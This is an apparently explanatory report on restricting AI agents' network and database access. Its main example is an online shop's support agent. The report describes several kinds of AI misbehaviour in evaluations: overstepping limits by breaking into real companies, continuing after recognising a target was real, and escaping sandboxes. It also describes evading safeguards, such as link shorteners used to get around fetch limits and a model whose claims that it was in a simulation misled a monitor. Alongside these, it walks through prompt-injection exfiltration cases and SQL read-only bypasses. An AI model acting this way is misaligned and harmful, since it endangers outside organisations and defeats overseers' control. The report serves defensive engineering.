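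Hiding a credential prevents theft, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection can still use it through the proxy while the session lasts. Restricting the agent's requests is therefore just as important. Anthropic's proxy refuses GitHub API requests for repositories outside the session. For other services, the administrator should restrict each key to the hosts that need it. If a masked key has no host list of its own, the local version of Claude Code sends it to any permitted domain when the request contains the key's placeholder.

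The proxy must read a request to insert a key, so it has to decrypt encrypted traffic, which requires certificates. If someone forgets to turn on decryption in Claude Code, the login fails safely because the server receives the placeholder instead of the key. A server's reply can reveal the key, for example when an error message repeats the request. For one class of secrets, Docker's proxy searches replies for the key in several encodings and masks it, but Docker warns that the proxy cannot recognise every form.

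A tool server outside the sandbox avoids decryption. The agent asks the server for a ticket, and the server logs in to the ticketing system with a credential the agent never receives. The shop already has separate tool servers, so this is the easier choice for its internal systems.

### A policy with three destinations

Suppose the shop uses a model provider's public interface and an outside mail service, so that the harness and the mail tool need the proxy as well as the courier tool. In simplified notation, the proxy's policy could be five lines long:

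```
allow  harness       api.model.example       port 443
allow  courier-tool  track.courier.example   port 443
allow  mail-tool     send.mail.example       port 443
deny   any           any                     any port
log    every decision
```

The first line lets the harness send prompts to the model provider. Port 443 is the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Specifying the port matters in some products. In Claude Code, for example, an entry without a port opens every port on that host.

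The second line lets the courier tool contact one exact host. In AWS's firewall, ".courier.example", with a leading dot, would match the courier's main site and all its subdomains, which might include a public forum or a file-sharing service. The rule also names the courier tool as the source, so an intruder in that tool can't contact the mail service.

The third line lets the mail tool reach the mail service, which can then deliver to any address in the world. The proxy checks the service's host name but has no information about the recipient, so the mail tool has to restrict who can receive mail, for example by accepting a case number and looking up the customer's address itself.

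The fourth line makes this a default-deny policy, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to the network. If the proxy reads the rules from top to bottom, this line blocks any request that matches none of the first three.

The last line records both permitted and refused requests. A refusal may be the first sign of an injection. The permitted requests show what the agent normally does, which the shop needs to know when it revises the list.

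### Building the allowlist and keeping it current

Few companies know in advance every host their software will contact, so many start by watching the traffic. AWS's *From log analysis to rule creation* explains how its firewall does this. After an administrator turns on traffic analysis, the firewall collects the names of websites for up to 30 days. For each domain, its report lists the number of attempts to reach it, the number of machines that made them, and the dates of the first and last attempts. The administrator can then copy chosen domains into a rule.

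The report shows what the machines contacted, but someone still has to decide which addresses to allow. It doesn't separate permitted attempts from blocked ones, and it will include an attacker's domain if the attacker was already receiving data. A thirty-day report can also miss rare tasks, such as a quarterly visit to a supplier's price list. Such gaps are more likely with an agent because its tasks are not fixed in advance.

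AWS suggests starting with broad rules, perhaps even allowing all .gov and .edu addresses, and narrowing them later. That is sensible for a company that can't risk an outage on existing servers that have no restrictions. AWS's guidance on data exfiltration, which covers agents specifically, recommends permitting only the endpoints they need. I think the narrower advice is right for the shop's agent, since strangers' emails can influence its requests from the first day. The shop can avoid most of the disruption by observing the agent's requests while it handles invented customers. The lookup filter in AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, suits this approach because it can first log names that are missing from the list and later block them.

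Lists of allowed addresses tend to grow for the sake of convenience. AWS notes that a page on its documentation site may not display fully unless the list includes cloudfront.net, a delivery network that many companies share. It also warns that an entry for .amazonaws.com covers public storage and other services that AWS hosts for its customers. The default list for Claude Code on the web includes that entry and more than a hundred others, mostly for downloading software. The shop's agent would need none of them, and an administrator can exclude the default list by clearing one checkbox.

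AWS maintains categories of domains, such as AI services, and updates them as new sites appear, which saves a business some of the work of maintaining its own lists. These categories work well for blocking, but allowing a whole category would let an agent reach sites that nobody at the business has examined.

Every entry should have a named owner and a reason, and the date of last use in the traffic report helps identify entries the shop can remove. After each change, someone should test the list in both directions. AWS's test script tries two sites that should load and two that the firewall should block. The blocked sites matter more, because nobody complains when a firewall stops filtering. According to AWS's documentation, for example, its domain filter by default checks only traffic from the network section where the firewall is installed. Traffic that a company routes in from other sections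 can pass unfiltered until an administrator adds their address ranges.

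## How network restrictions fail

Restrictions on AI agents can fail through gaps in coverage, like the one AWS's default setting can leave, but they also fail in other ways. Permitted destinations have relayed data to outsiders, and harmless-looking requests have carried it out one letter at a time. In other cases, everyone assumed a restriction was in place when it wasn't, or the isolation software had a flaw. The best-documented cases date from 2025 and 2026.

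### Permitted destinations that pass data on

An allowlist doesn't control what the permitted destinations do with a request. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security found in 2025, depended on this. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. An outsider only had to send one email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. According to SC Media, the data within reach included Outlook mail, OneDrive storage, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

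Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential text in the image's web address. Loading the image would send that text to whoever ran the server. To prevent this, Microsoft allowed the page to load images only from a list of domains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the people who found the flaw searched the permitted domains, particularly those of SharePoint and Teams, for a way around this restriction. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, trace the leak to a permitted Teams service that acted as a proxy and could forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything, and said that no attacker had exploited it.

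Salesforce's Agentforce service lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. The security company Noma found that an outsider could hide instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and an agent reading the enquiry could then put customers' email addresses into an image address. Salesforce's list of allowed domains included one that had expired, so anyone could buy it and receive the data, according to Noma's account in Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

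Salesforce learned of this flaw, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025 and introduced new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce took back the expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The second fix relies on another allowlist, so someone still has to check periodically who owns each domain on it.

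Both leaks used images, which the software displaying an answer usually loads automatically. The online shop's proxy covers its harness and tools, but an employee's browser may connect to the internet without going through the proxy. If a case summary contained such an image, the browser could send out a customer's address even though the proxy's allowlist had no gaps. The simplest fix is to display the agent's output as plain text, and a support team would lose very little.

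### Data in the choice of links

A side channel carries information through something other than the content of a message. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, July 2026) demonstrated one in Anthropic's Claude chat assistant, which keeps a summary of what it has learned about each user. Claude also has a tool that can fetch web pages but can't submit anything to them.

Anthropic had foreseen that someone might trick the assistant into writing personal data into a web address. The assistant's fetch tool therefore accepted an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page the tool had already fetched linked to it. Paul built a site whose pages had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The assistant followed only links the site provided, as the rule required, but the order in which it followed them spelled out the user's name in the site's logs. With a plausible cover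 story on the page, the assistant revealed Paul's name, employer and home town, and the conversation looked ordinary to the user.

Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request could convey at most log₂ 27 (about 4.75) bits. A ten-character name took ten requests.

The tool's rule checked where an address came from, and this one came from the attacker's page. A list of permitted hosts would have blocked the site. The shop can go further and have its courier tool accept only a parcel number, build the address itself and follow no links. An injected instruction could still hide a few digits in the parcel number, but only the courier would receive them.

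Name lookups are another side channel, and they stay open if the shop filters only its connections.

### A restriction that was never in force

The most serious cases involved an open internet connection rather than a hidden channel. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that ran with internet access while everyone involved believed there was none. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

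Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The models in these tests had their safety training but lacked the safeguards of released products, such as the classifiers that block cyberattacks. Anthropic leaves those safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do, and notes that this is safe only if the isolation works.

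In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company found them while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
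| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials stolen from one of them | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
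| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to how models behave with an open connection, because most of the runs probably didn't have one. In a similar exercise, again without the cyber safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that isolation prevented a good deal of harm in the runs where it worked. The institute no longer enables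 internet access as standard in such tests.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 test from intermediate points with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model's behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

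Nobody asks the shop's agent to attack anything, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in normal use. The configuration error is a much more ordinary problem. If one company hosts the shop's agent and another supplies its tools, each may assume that the other has blocked outbound connections. The shop might then give the agent broader access to customer records than it would have if it had known the agent was online.

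### Flaws in the isolation software

A correctly configured restriction can also fail because of a fault in the software that enforces it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Administrators can't fix a flaw that nobody has found, but they can install updates promptly and choose stronger isolation for riskier work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and asks its unreleased models to try to escape, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

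Anthropic also ran automated checks on transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no run in which a model had broken through the sandbox software. The checks did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to the compromise of an outside system. A business with limited time should probably check its settings first.

A second barrier helps against both problems if it doesn't depend on the first. If an attacker's code escapes from the sandbox around the shop's courier tool, a firewall on a different machine still blocks every route to the internet except the proxy. Anthropic has applied the same idea on a larger scale by blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

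### Unintended actions on open websites

Some work requires live websites, so the network has to be open to some extent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case in which Claude then did something nobody had intended:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
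- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sensitive form was a police department's tip page and that the tip was invented. It also notes that the post doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs that contained them, so outsiders can't estimate how common they are.

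Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It reports that the new tools blocked every case in the post, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since Anthropic presumably knew of at least some of these cases when it built the tools. The suspension also has a drawback, because some of the tests deliberately used live websites to grade Claude on realistic tasks.

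An allowlist of host names can't allow a model to read the police page while blocking it from submitting the form on that page. Doing so requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic or a tool that can only retrieve pages.

Network restrictions can also fail when a link goes through a shortener, a website that forwards visitors to another address. A tool that checks only the first address misses the real destination, but a proxy that checks every new connection also checks the second host.

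### Testing the boundary from inside

Before July, Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside partners who test models with reduced safeguards to verify, before every evaluation, that the only open connection leads to the model's own interface. The model under test should also review the configuration for a way out and then try to escape. People should supervise this closely, and the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic advises running the escape test without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

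Anthropic doesn't require this of ordinary customers, and an online shop hardly needs a model that tries to break out of its support system. A short script would cover most of the same ground. It should run on the same machine as the tool and under the same account, because another machine may be subject to different rules. For the courier tool, it could make six attempts:

| Attempt | Correct result | What any other result means |
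|---|---|---|
| Open the courier's tracking page through the proxy | The page loads | The tool can't do its job |
| Open an unlisted website through the proxy | The proxy refuses | The allowlist is not in force |
| Connect directly to an outside numerical address | The connection fails | Programs can bypass the proxy |
| Look up a name in a domain that the shop owns | The shop's outside name server receives nothing | Lookups can carry data out |
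| Request the cloud metadata address | The request fails | The tool may be able to obtain the machine's credentials |
| Contact another tool server | The firewall drops the attempt | The zones are not separate |

The fourth attempt requires someone to check the receiving end. An error message on the tool's machine shows that the connection failed, but the lookup may already have left the network. The shop therefore needs its own name server outside the network, where it can see which lookups arrive.

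The shop should run the script after every change to the network and at regular intervals. One of Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests had an open connection in January, and the company did not identify it until August.

Someone has to watch the traffic between tests. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and in one, the model scanned thousands of outside targets. A simple count of destinations would have exposed that run early. The shop permits only three outside hosts, so it can set an alarm for any successful connection to any other host and get few false alarms. It shouldn't rely on victims to report an intrusion, because neither of the organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed anything.

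The traffic record should come from the network, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them as well. A firewall log would have recorded the connection to the public software registry regardless of what the model wrote.

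The speed of the response also matters. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs. If the shop's agent sent out one customer record per second, it would send 1,800 in half an hour. The shop would do better to block unlisted connections automatically and let staff investigate afterwards.

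A prompt's statement about network access is not evidence of the actual configuration. In the July incidents, the prompts contained a false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong. Asking the model whether it is online isn't a useful test either, since its answer may only repeat the prompt's claim.

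### What an imperfect restriction achieves

A restriction with gaps still makes an attack harder to build. EchoLeak had to get past a classifier that looked for injected instructions, avoid a filter that removed links, use images that load automatically, and find a permitted service that would forward the request. Reddy and Gujral describe these as a chain of separate bypasses. Each control in the chain had a weakness, but fixing any one of them would have stopped that version of the attack.

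Restrictions can also limit how much data gets out. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customer records of 50 characters each, and the only remaining leak is a side channel like Paul's, which carries one character per request. Copying all the records would take 500,000 requests, or almost six days at one request per second. The shop would have plenty of time to notice, if someone looked at the logs. On an open network, an agent could send all the records in a single upload.

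Slowing a leak protects small secrets much less. A twelve-letter password would leak through the same channel in twelve seconds, probably before anyone had seen an alert, so passwords and keys still need to be kept where the agent can't read them.

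## How read-only access is enforced

Network restrictions don't protect the shop's order history from its own agent, because the agent reaches the database over a permitted connection. Read-only access can protect it, but how well depends on where the shop enforces that access. There are seven usual places, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Where "read-only" is set | What enforces it | Who could undo it |
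|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing outside the model | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| The MCP label on a tool | The harness, if it acts on the label | The tool server's developer |
| The harness's list of tools | The harness | Anyone who can edit its settings |
| The tool server's own checks | The tool server | Its developer, or an attacker who finds a request the checks miss |
| The scope of the credential | The target system, on each request | Anyone who can approve a wider credential |
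| The rights of the account | The target system, on each request | The system's administrators and the data's owner |
| A separate copy of the data | The lack of a route back to the original | Whoever runs the copying |

The first row is there because people rely on it. Microsoft lists "the agent will only do X" as a common mistake.

### Labels and tool lists

An MCP server describes each of its tools to the harness, and the description can include a label, `readOnlyHint`, stating that the tool changes nothing. A harness might then run that tool without asking the user. Under the standard, a harness should assume that a tool without the label can change and even destroy data. According to the protocol's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers leave the labels out, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply this assumption.

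The label is only the developer's claim about the tool. A malicious server can put it on a tool that deletes files, and an honest developer can forget to update it when the code changes. The standard therefore requires harnesses to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The blog recommends using labels to decide when to ask the user, and using enforced controls wherever someone needs a guarantee.

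Nobody seems to have measured how many of these labels are accurate. The nearest figure covers the tools' descriptions, not their labels. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) examined 31,000 tools on 2,031 servers and found that 96.1% of the descriptions contained no warning word such as "irreversible" or "deletes". The sample included tools that need no warning, such as more than 6,000 whose names begin with "get" or "list". PolicyLayer sells a gateway that filters tool calls, so it benefits from an alarming number.

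A harness can also leave writing tools off its list and refuse any call to them, whatever the model produces. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that works roughly like this, and the MCP blog reports that about 17% of the server's users turn it on. Most servers could be restricted this way, since only 44 of the 1,705 servers with three or more tools in PolicyLayer's data had no reading tool.

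The same data show why the list needs pruning. About 42% of the servers had at least one tool that could destroy data or run commands. If servers were independent, a harness connected to five of them would have about a 94% chance of including at least one such tool (1 − 0.578⁵).

A tool list can't separate reading from writing when one tool does both, such as a general "run this database query" tool. The tool server then has to distinguish reads from writes.

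### Checks inside the tool server

Checks of this kind have failed repeatedly. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database. The server let an agent write its own queries in SQL, the database's query language, and was advertised as read-only. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands that PostgreSQL treats as a unit and in which it refuses most writes. However, the server accepted several commands in a single query, so a query could end the transaction early and then run more commands outside it. An attacker who got such a query to the agent could have deleted every table the database account was allowed to delete.

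A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the published package still had the flaw. In August, when Datadog published its findings, people were downloading that package about 21,000 times a week.

Other servers had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes one that checked whether the text began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, although more commands could follow it. AWS's PostgreSQL server checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs, but AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed on 4 September that the list was incomplete. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse flaw in the same component, which could let an attacker run operating-system commands on the machine hosting a self-managed database. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*,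 a vendor's guide, reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only modes in 14 SQL servers in 2026.

These checks are hard to write because SQL can cause changes in many ways, and the tool server has to recognise them all. The database can already identify the commands that write, since it has to carry them out. AWS says the "strongest control" is to connect with an account that has only the rights it needs, so that the database enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". If Anthropic's server had used such an account, it would still have had the flaw, but the deletion would have failed.

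The quality of the tool server still matters when the account is read-only. Datadog found that an attacker without write permission could shorten the time limit on a shared database connection, causing other users' queries to fail. Datadog's fix makes the server accept only one command at a time and discard the connection after each call.

The shop's support agent can avoid the problem more simply because it needs only a few kinds of lookup. The tool server can store prewritten queries and accept a case number from the agent. An analyst's agent would probably have to write its own SQL, so it depends much more on the database's limits.

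A tool server can also leave enforcement to the database. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this at Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Adding `read_only=true` to the address of Supabase's MCP server makes every query run as a read-only database user, and another parameter limits the connection to one project. The database then refuses writes, but the read-only parameter is still part of the harness's settings, and someone who can edit those settings could presumably remove it.

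### A read-only role in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL calls its accounts roles. A new role has no right to read or change other roles' tables, so the administrator only has to grant what the agent needs. The following commands, run by a superuser (an account exempt from most permission checks), would give the shop's agent read access to open support cases. They omit the password.

```sql
CREATE ROLE view_owner NOLOGIN;
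CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 5;

GRANT SELECT ON public.cases TO view_owner;
ALTER TABLE public.cases ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY open_only ON public.cases
  FOR SELECT TO view_owner USING (status = 'open');

CREATE SCHEMA agent;
CREATE VIEW agent.cases AS
  SELECT id, customer_name, order_no, summary FROM public.cases;
ALTER VIEW agent.cases OWNER TO view_owner;

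GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON agent.cases TO support_agent;

ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The agent logs in as `support_agent` and can read only one view, which is a stored query that looks like a table. This view shows four columns of the case table. If the table also has a column for payment details, the agent cannot query that column.

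The policy limits the rows to open cases, but it is easy to bypass by accident because PostgreSQL exempts superusers and, normally, the table's owner. A view reads its table with the rights of the view's owner, so if one role owned both, the agent would see closed cases too. The example therefore gives the view to `view_owner`, a role that owns no tables and that nobody can log in as.

Turning on row-level security also affects the database's other users. A role sees no rows if no policy applies to it, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*. The shop has to write policies for its other software before turning the feature on, or its order pages may go blank.

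Giving the agent PostgreSQL's built-in `pg_read_all_data` role is quicker than granting read access table by table, and it doesn't allow writes either. But the role covers every table, including any created later. Row-level policies still apply.

The last two lines set a five-second limit on each command and make transactions read-only by default. PostgreSQL has no setting for the number of rows a role may fetch, so the tool server has to enforce a limit, such as 20 rows per query. It should also count the rows it returns per hour, because the agent can send another query.

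### Session settings and missing rights

The last line of the example is among the weakest protections, although it appears to make the role read-only. It sets `default_transaction_read_only`, which only determines how transactions begin in a session (one login's period of work). According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a session can override this default for an individual transaction. For that reason, postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, a reference page on the setting, describes it as "not really a security setting". AWS's advice to "force read-only transactions at the role level" therefore overstates the protection, because a setting attached to a role is also only a default. The five-second limit is likewise a default that a session can override.

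If an injected instruction makes the agent send a command to delete the cases, PostgreSQL checks whether `support_agent` may delete from that table and refuses the command. The agent can turn off the read-only default first, but PostgreSQL will still refuse. The role can't grant itself a right it lacks. Only an administrator, the table's owner or someone they have authorized to grant the right can do so.

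The setting is still useful because it guards against mistakes in the grants, such as an administrator giving the role `UPDATE` on the wrong table, provided nobody is deliberately trying to get around it. Even then, a read-only transaction can write to temporary tables and, according to the manual, "does not prevent all writes to disk".

### How a SELECT can change data

A `SELECT` can call functions, which are small programs stored in the database. The shop's developers might have written one called `close_case`, which marks a case as closed and returns its number. Anyone checking only the first word of `SELECT close_case(745)` would take it for a read, but the command changes a record.

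PostgreSQL permits this by default. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a function is `VOLATILE` unless its developer chooses another category, and a `VOLATILE` function "can do anything, including modifying the database". A function normally runs with the caller's rights, so PostgreSQL would refuse the agent's role the update inside `close_case`. But a developer can mark the function `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's rights, as CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) explains. Such a function is a confused deputy that the shop has built on purpose, perhaps so that junior staff can close cases without being able to edit them.

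| What the function does | The role has no write rights | The transaction is read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Updates a table with the caller's rights | Fails | Fails |
| Updates a table with its owner's rights | Works, if the owner may write | Fails |
| Changes something outside the database | Can work | Can work |

In the second row, the weaker protection stops a change that the stronger one allows. An attacker who controls the SQL can still switch off the weaker protection before calling the function, so the shop should remove the right to call it.

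Every PostgreSQL role may run a newly created function unless someone changes the default. In *PG16.1 security breach?*, a discussion on PostgreSQL's mailing list, Zwettler described creating a role, granting it nothing, and finding that it could immediately run a function that changed a database's owner. Conway replied with the manual's advice to revoke the right to run a function from everyone and then grant it to selected roles. The shop should do this for its existing functions and change the default for each role that creates new ones. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* adds that the strongest protection is tight control over who can define functions.

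### A separate copy

The shop can also have the agent query a read replica instead of the original database. A read replica is a second database server that continuously receives the first one's changes and answers queries. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, every transaction on a replica is read-only, and no session can change that. A function that updates a table fails there regardless of who owns it, and sessions can't use even temporary tables.

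Replicas have two drawbacks. Changes reach them after a delay, so the agent may tell a customer that a refund is still pending when the shop has just paid it. PostgreSQL may also cancel a long query that conflicts with an incoming change, and the tool server then has to run the query again.

The replica stops being read-only if the main server fails and the shop promotes the replica to replace it. Sessions stay connected during the switch and can write afterwards. The agent should therefore use the restricted role on the replica too. This takes no extra work because the replica copies roles and grants from the main server.

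A function on a replica can still write to a different database or act outside the database. The shop's firewall blocks most of this by not letting data stores open connections, but a replica normally has to connect to the main server to fetch changes. The shop can configure the main server to accept only replication logins from the replica's address, so that a function can't use the same route to change the original data.

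The shop could go further with a nightly export, in which the administration zone copies the open cases to a separate database that has no connection to the original. Even an agent with full write access there could damage only the copy, which the shop could replace the next night. An export works well for sales analysis, but a support agent needs current cases, so the shop would give it the replica or the restricted role on the main server. Neither the replica nor the export stops an agent from disclosing what it reads.

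### Files and cloud accounts

A read-only mount enforces read-only access to files. The operating system lets the agent's container read a folder but blocks every attempt to change, add or delete files in it. An agent that answers questions about the shop's contracts could work this way. The protection fails if the container has enough privileges to remount the folder as writable, or if it can write to the folder through another path.

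A read-only mount protects files, but it doesn't block commands sent through a socket, a folder entry that connects to a running program. Developers sometimes give a container access to the socket that controls Docker, the software that runs containers, and mount it read-only to be safe. The container then can't delete the socket, but it can still send Docker commands, including one to start a new container with write access to the whole machine.

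Cloud companies attach permissions to roles, and their services check the role on each request. Many offer a ready-made role for reading. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent's first job is only to find problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems too, it adds a broad write role without redesigning anything. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and making repairs, with the repair role available only for the length of a task. It also recommends that every service check permissions itself, because a service that relies on the agent's harness to check them becomes the weakest point.

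### Scopes and GET requests

Web services usually limit a credential with scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail", and check each request against them. Scopes can be narrower than the account's own permissions, so an employee who can delete tickets can give the agent a token that only allows reading them. But the employee can later approve a token with broader scopes, perhaps by clicking through a login page without reading it.

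If a service has no suitable scope, restricting the agent to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to open a page, does not guarantee read-only access. Web standards reserve GET for retrieving things, but developers can ignore them. Many emails contain links that confirm a booking or cancel a subscription as soon as someone opens them. If the shop's agent could open any link on the courier's site, it might cancel a delivery by opening one.

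A more serious case occurred in Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines. Each machine runs a service that supplies measurements and logs and can also run commands inside the containers. One permission covered almost all of these functions, and administrators routinely gave monitoring tools its "get" form, which appears to allow only reading. The researcher Graham Helton showed that this form was enough to run commands in any container on the machines a tool could reach. *Almost Everybody is Affected* (Filiba, 2026) dates his report to 26 January 2026.

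This happened because some commands travel over a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that always opens with a GET request. According to Kubernetes (2026), the service treated that request as a read and never checked whether the tool was allowed to run the command that followed. Helton had reported the problem privately, and the project closed the report as intended behaviour. Helton counted 69 affected Helm charts (ready-made installation packages).

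Kubernetes was already testing a fix and made it permanent in version 1.36 in April. Administrators can now let a tool read measurements and nothing else. Kubernetes kept the old permission unchanged so that existing tools don't break. Upgrading therefore doesn't close the gap until someone replaces that permission in each tool.

### How a read-only connection gains write access

OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that currently only reads. For example, the shop might have approved a ticket connector that searches and displays tickets, and the next release might also let it close them. If the harness loads whatever tools the server offers, the model will get the new tool without anyone at the shop approving it.

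OpenAI recommends that companies block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The harness can block them by checking tool names against a fixed list. It should also compare each tool's description and inputs with the approved version, because an update can add a "status" field to an existing search tool without changing its name.

The credential matters more than the list. If the shop gave the connector a read-only token, the new action fails until someone approves a broader one, and the approval request draws attention to the change. If the shop accepted a broad token at the start because the connector only read data anyway, the update can begin writing immediately.

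The database can drift as well, through new functions and promoted replicas, without any change to a connector.

The shop can catch much of this by adding a write attempt to the script that tests its network. The script should log in to the database with the agent's own credential, try to change an invented case, and then try to call a function that would change it. It has to connect directly, because if the tool server refused the change, the test wouldn't show whether the database would have allowed it.

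## What a read-only agent can still disclose

Even if every write attempt in the shop's test script fails, the agent can still do harm by reading customers' names, addresses and orders and passing them to someone who shouldn't have them.

Disclosure is often harder to undo than a change. If an agent garbles 200 customer addresses, the shop can restore them from last night's backup and lose at most a day's corrections, but a backup doesn't help if the agent sends the addresses to a stranger. Disclosure is also harder to notice, because copying leaves the original data intact, while a deletion would soon stop the order pages from working. OpenAI says more cautiously that disclosure "cannot always be undone". The shop can replace a leaked password in minutes, for example, but it can't retrieve a leaked home address, and the customer can't change it. Some other actions, such as sending a payment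 or an email, also can't be taken back.

### An assistant that revealed peer reviews

A read-only agent can make a harmful disclosure even when nobody is attacking it. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, an assistant used inside the software consultancy Evil Martians. Employees ask Ocean about projects, staffing and time off, and it answers by writing SQL queries. Its database tool accepted any single `SELECT` and refused commands that change data. Nobody had limited what Ocean could read, because much of the data was already open to the whole company. This became a risk when the company moved its peer reviews into the same application.

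The chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal employee reviews, and the team wasn't sure. They loaded demonstration data and asked for all active review assignments, with the written feedback and scores. Ocean returned them and added the reviewers' names, unasked. The team had not tried to trick it. The test proves that the gap existed, but because the data was invented, it doesn't prove that any employee had read a colleague's real review.

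The application's Ruby code checked who could see which review whenever an employee opened a page. Ocean queried the database directly and bypassed that code, so it answered with the application's access instead of the employee's. This is a confused deputy problem, and it occurred without anyone trying to trick Ocean. Through the same direct access, Ocean could also read the application's settings, old versions of records and its own chats.

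The shop's restricted PostgreSQL role would only partly prevent this. It hides payment details from everyone, but all the support staff share it, so the database can't distinguish a trainee from a manager.

### Applying the application's own rules

The team could have removed the SQL tool, but then Ocean could not have answered unforeseen questions, such as which projects two people had worked on at the same time. Copying the rules into the database would have meant maintaining them in two places, and SQLite, the application's database, has no per-user roles. The team also decided against adding the rules to each query automatically, because employees' privacy would then have depended on a home-made query rewriter.

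The permission code for each table now declares which rows and columns the current user may get through Ocean. For peer reviews, users can get only the identifiers and dates of active assignments in which they are the reviewer, not feedback or scores. Ocean can't use a table without a declaration, so a new table starts out closed.

A request then takes one of two paths:

- **Tables open to everyone.** Ocean can still write its own SQL. A parser lists every table in the query, and the tool rejects the query if any of them is restricted.
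- **Restricted tables.** Ocean supplies the table's name, the columns it wants and some simple filters. The application builds the query and limits it to the current user's rows and columns.

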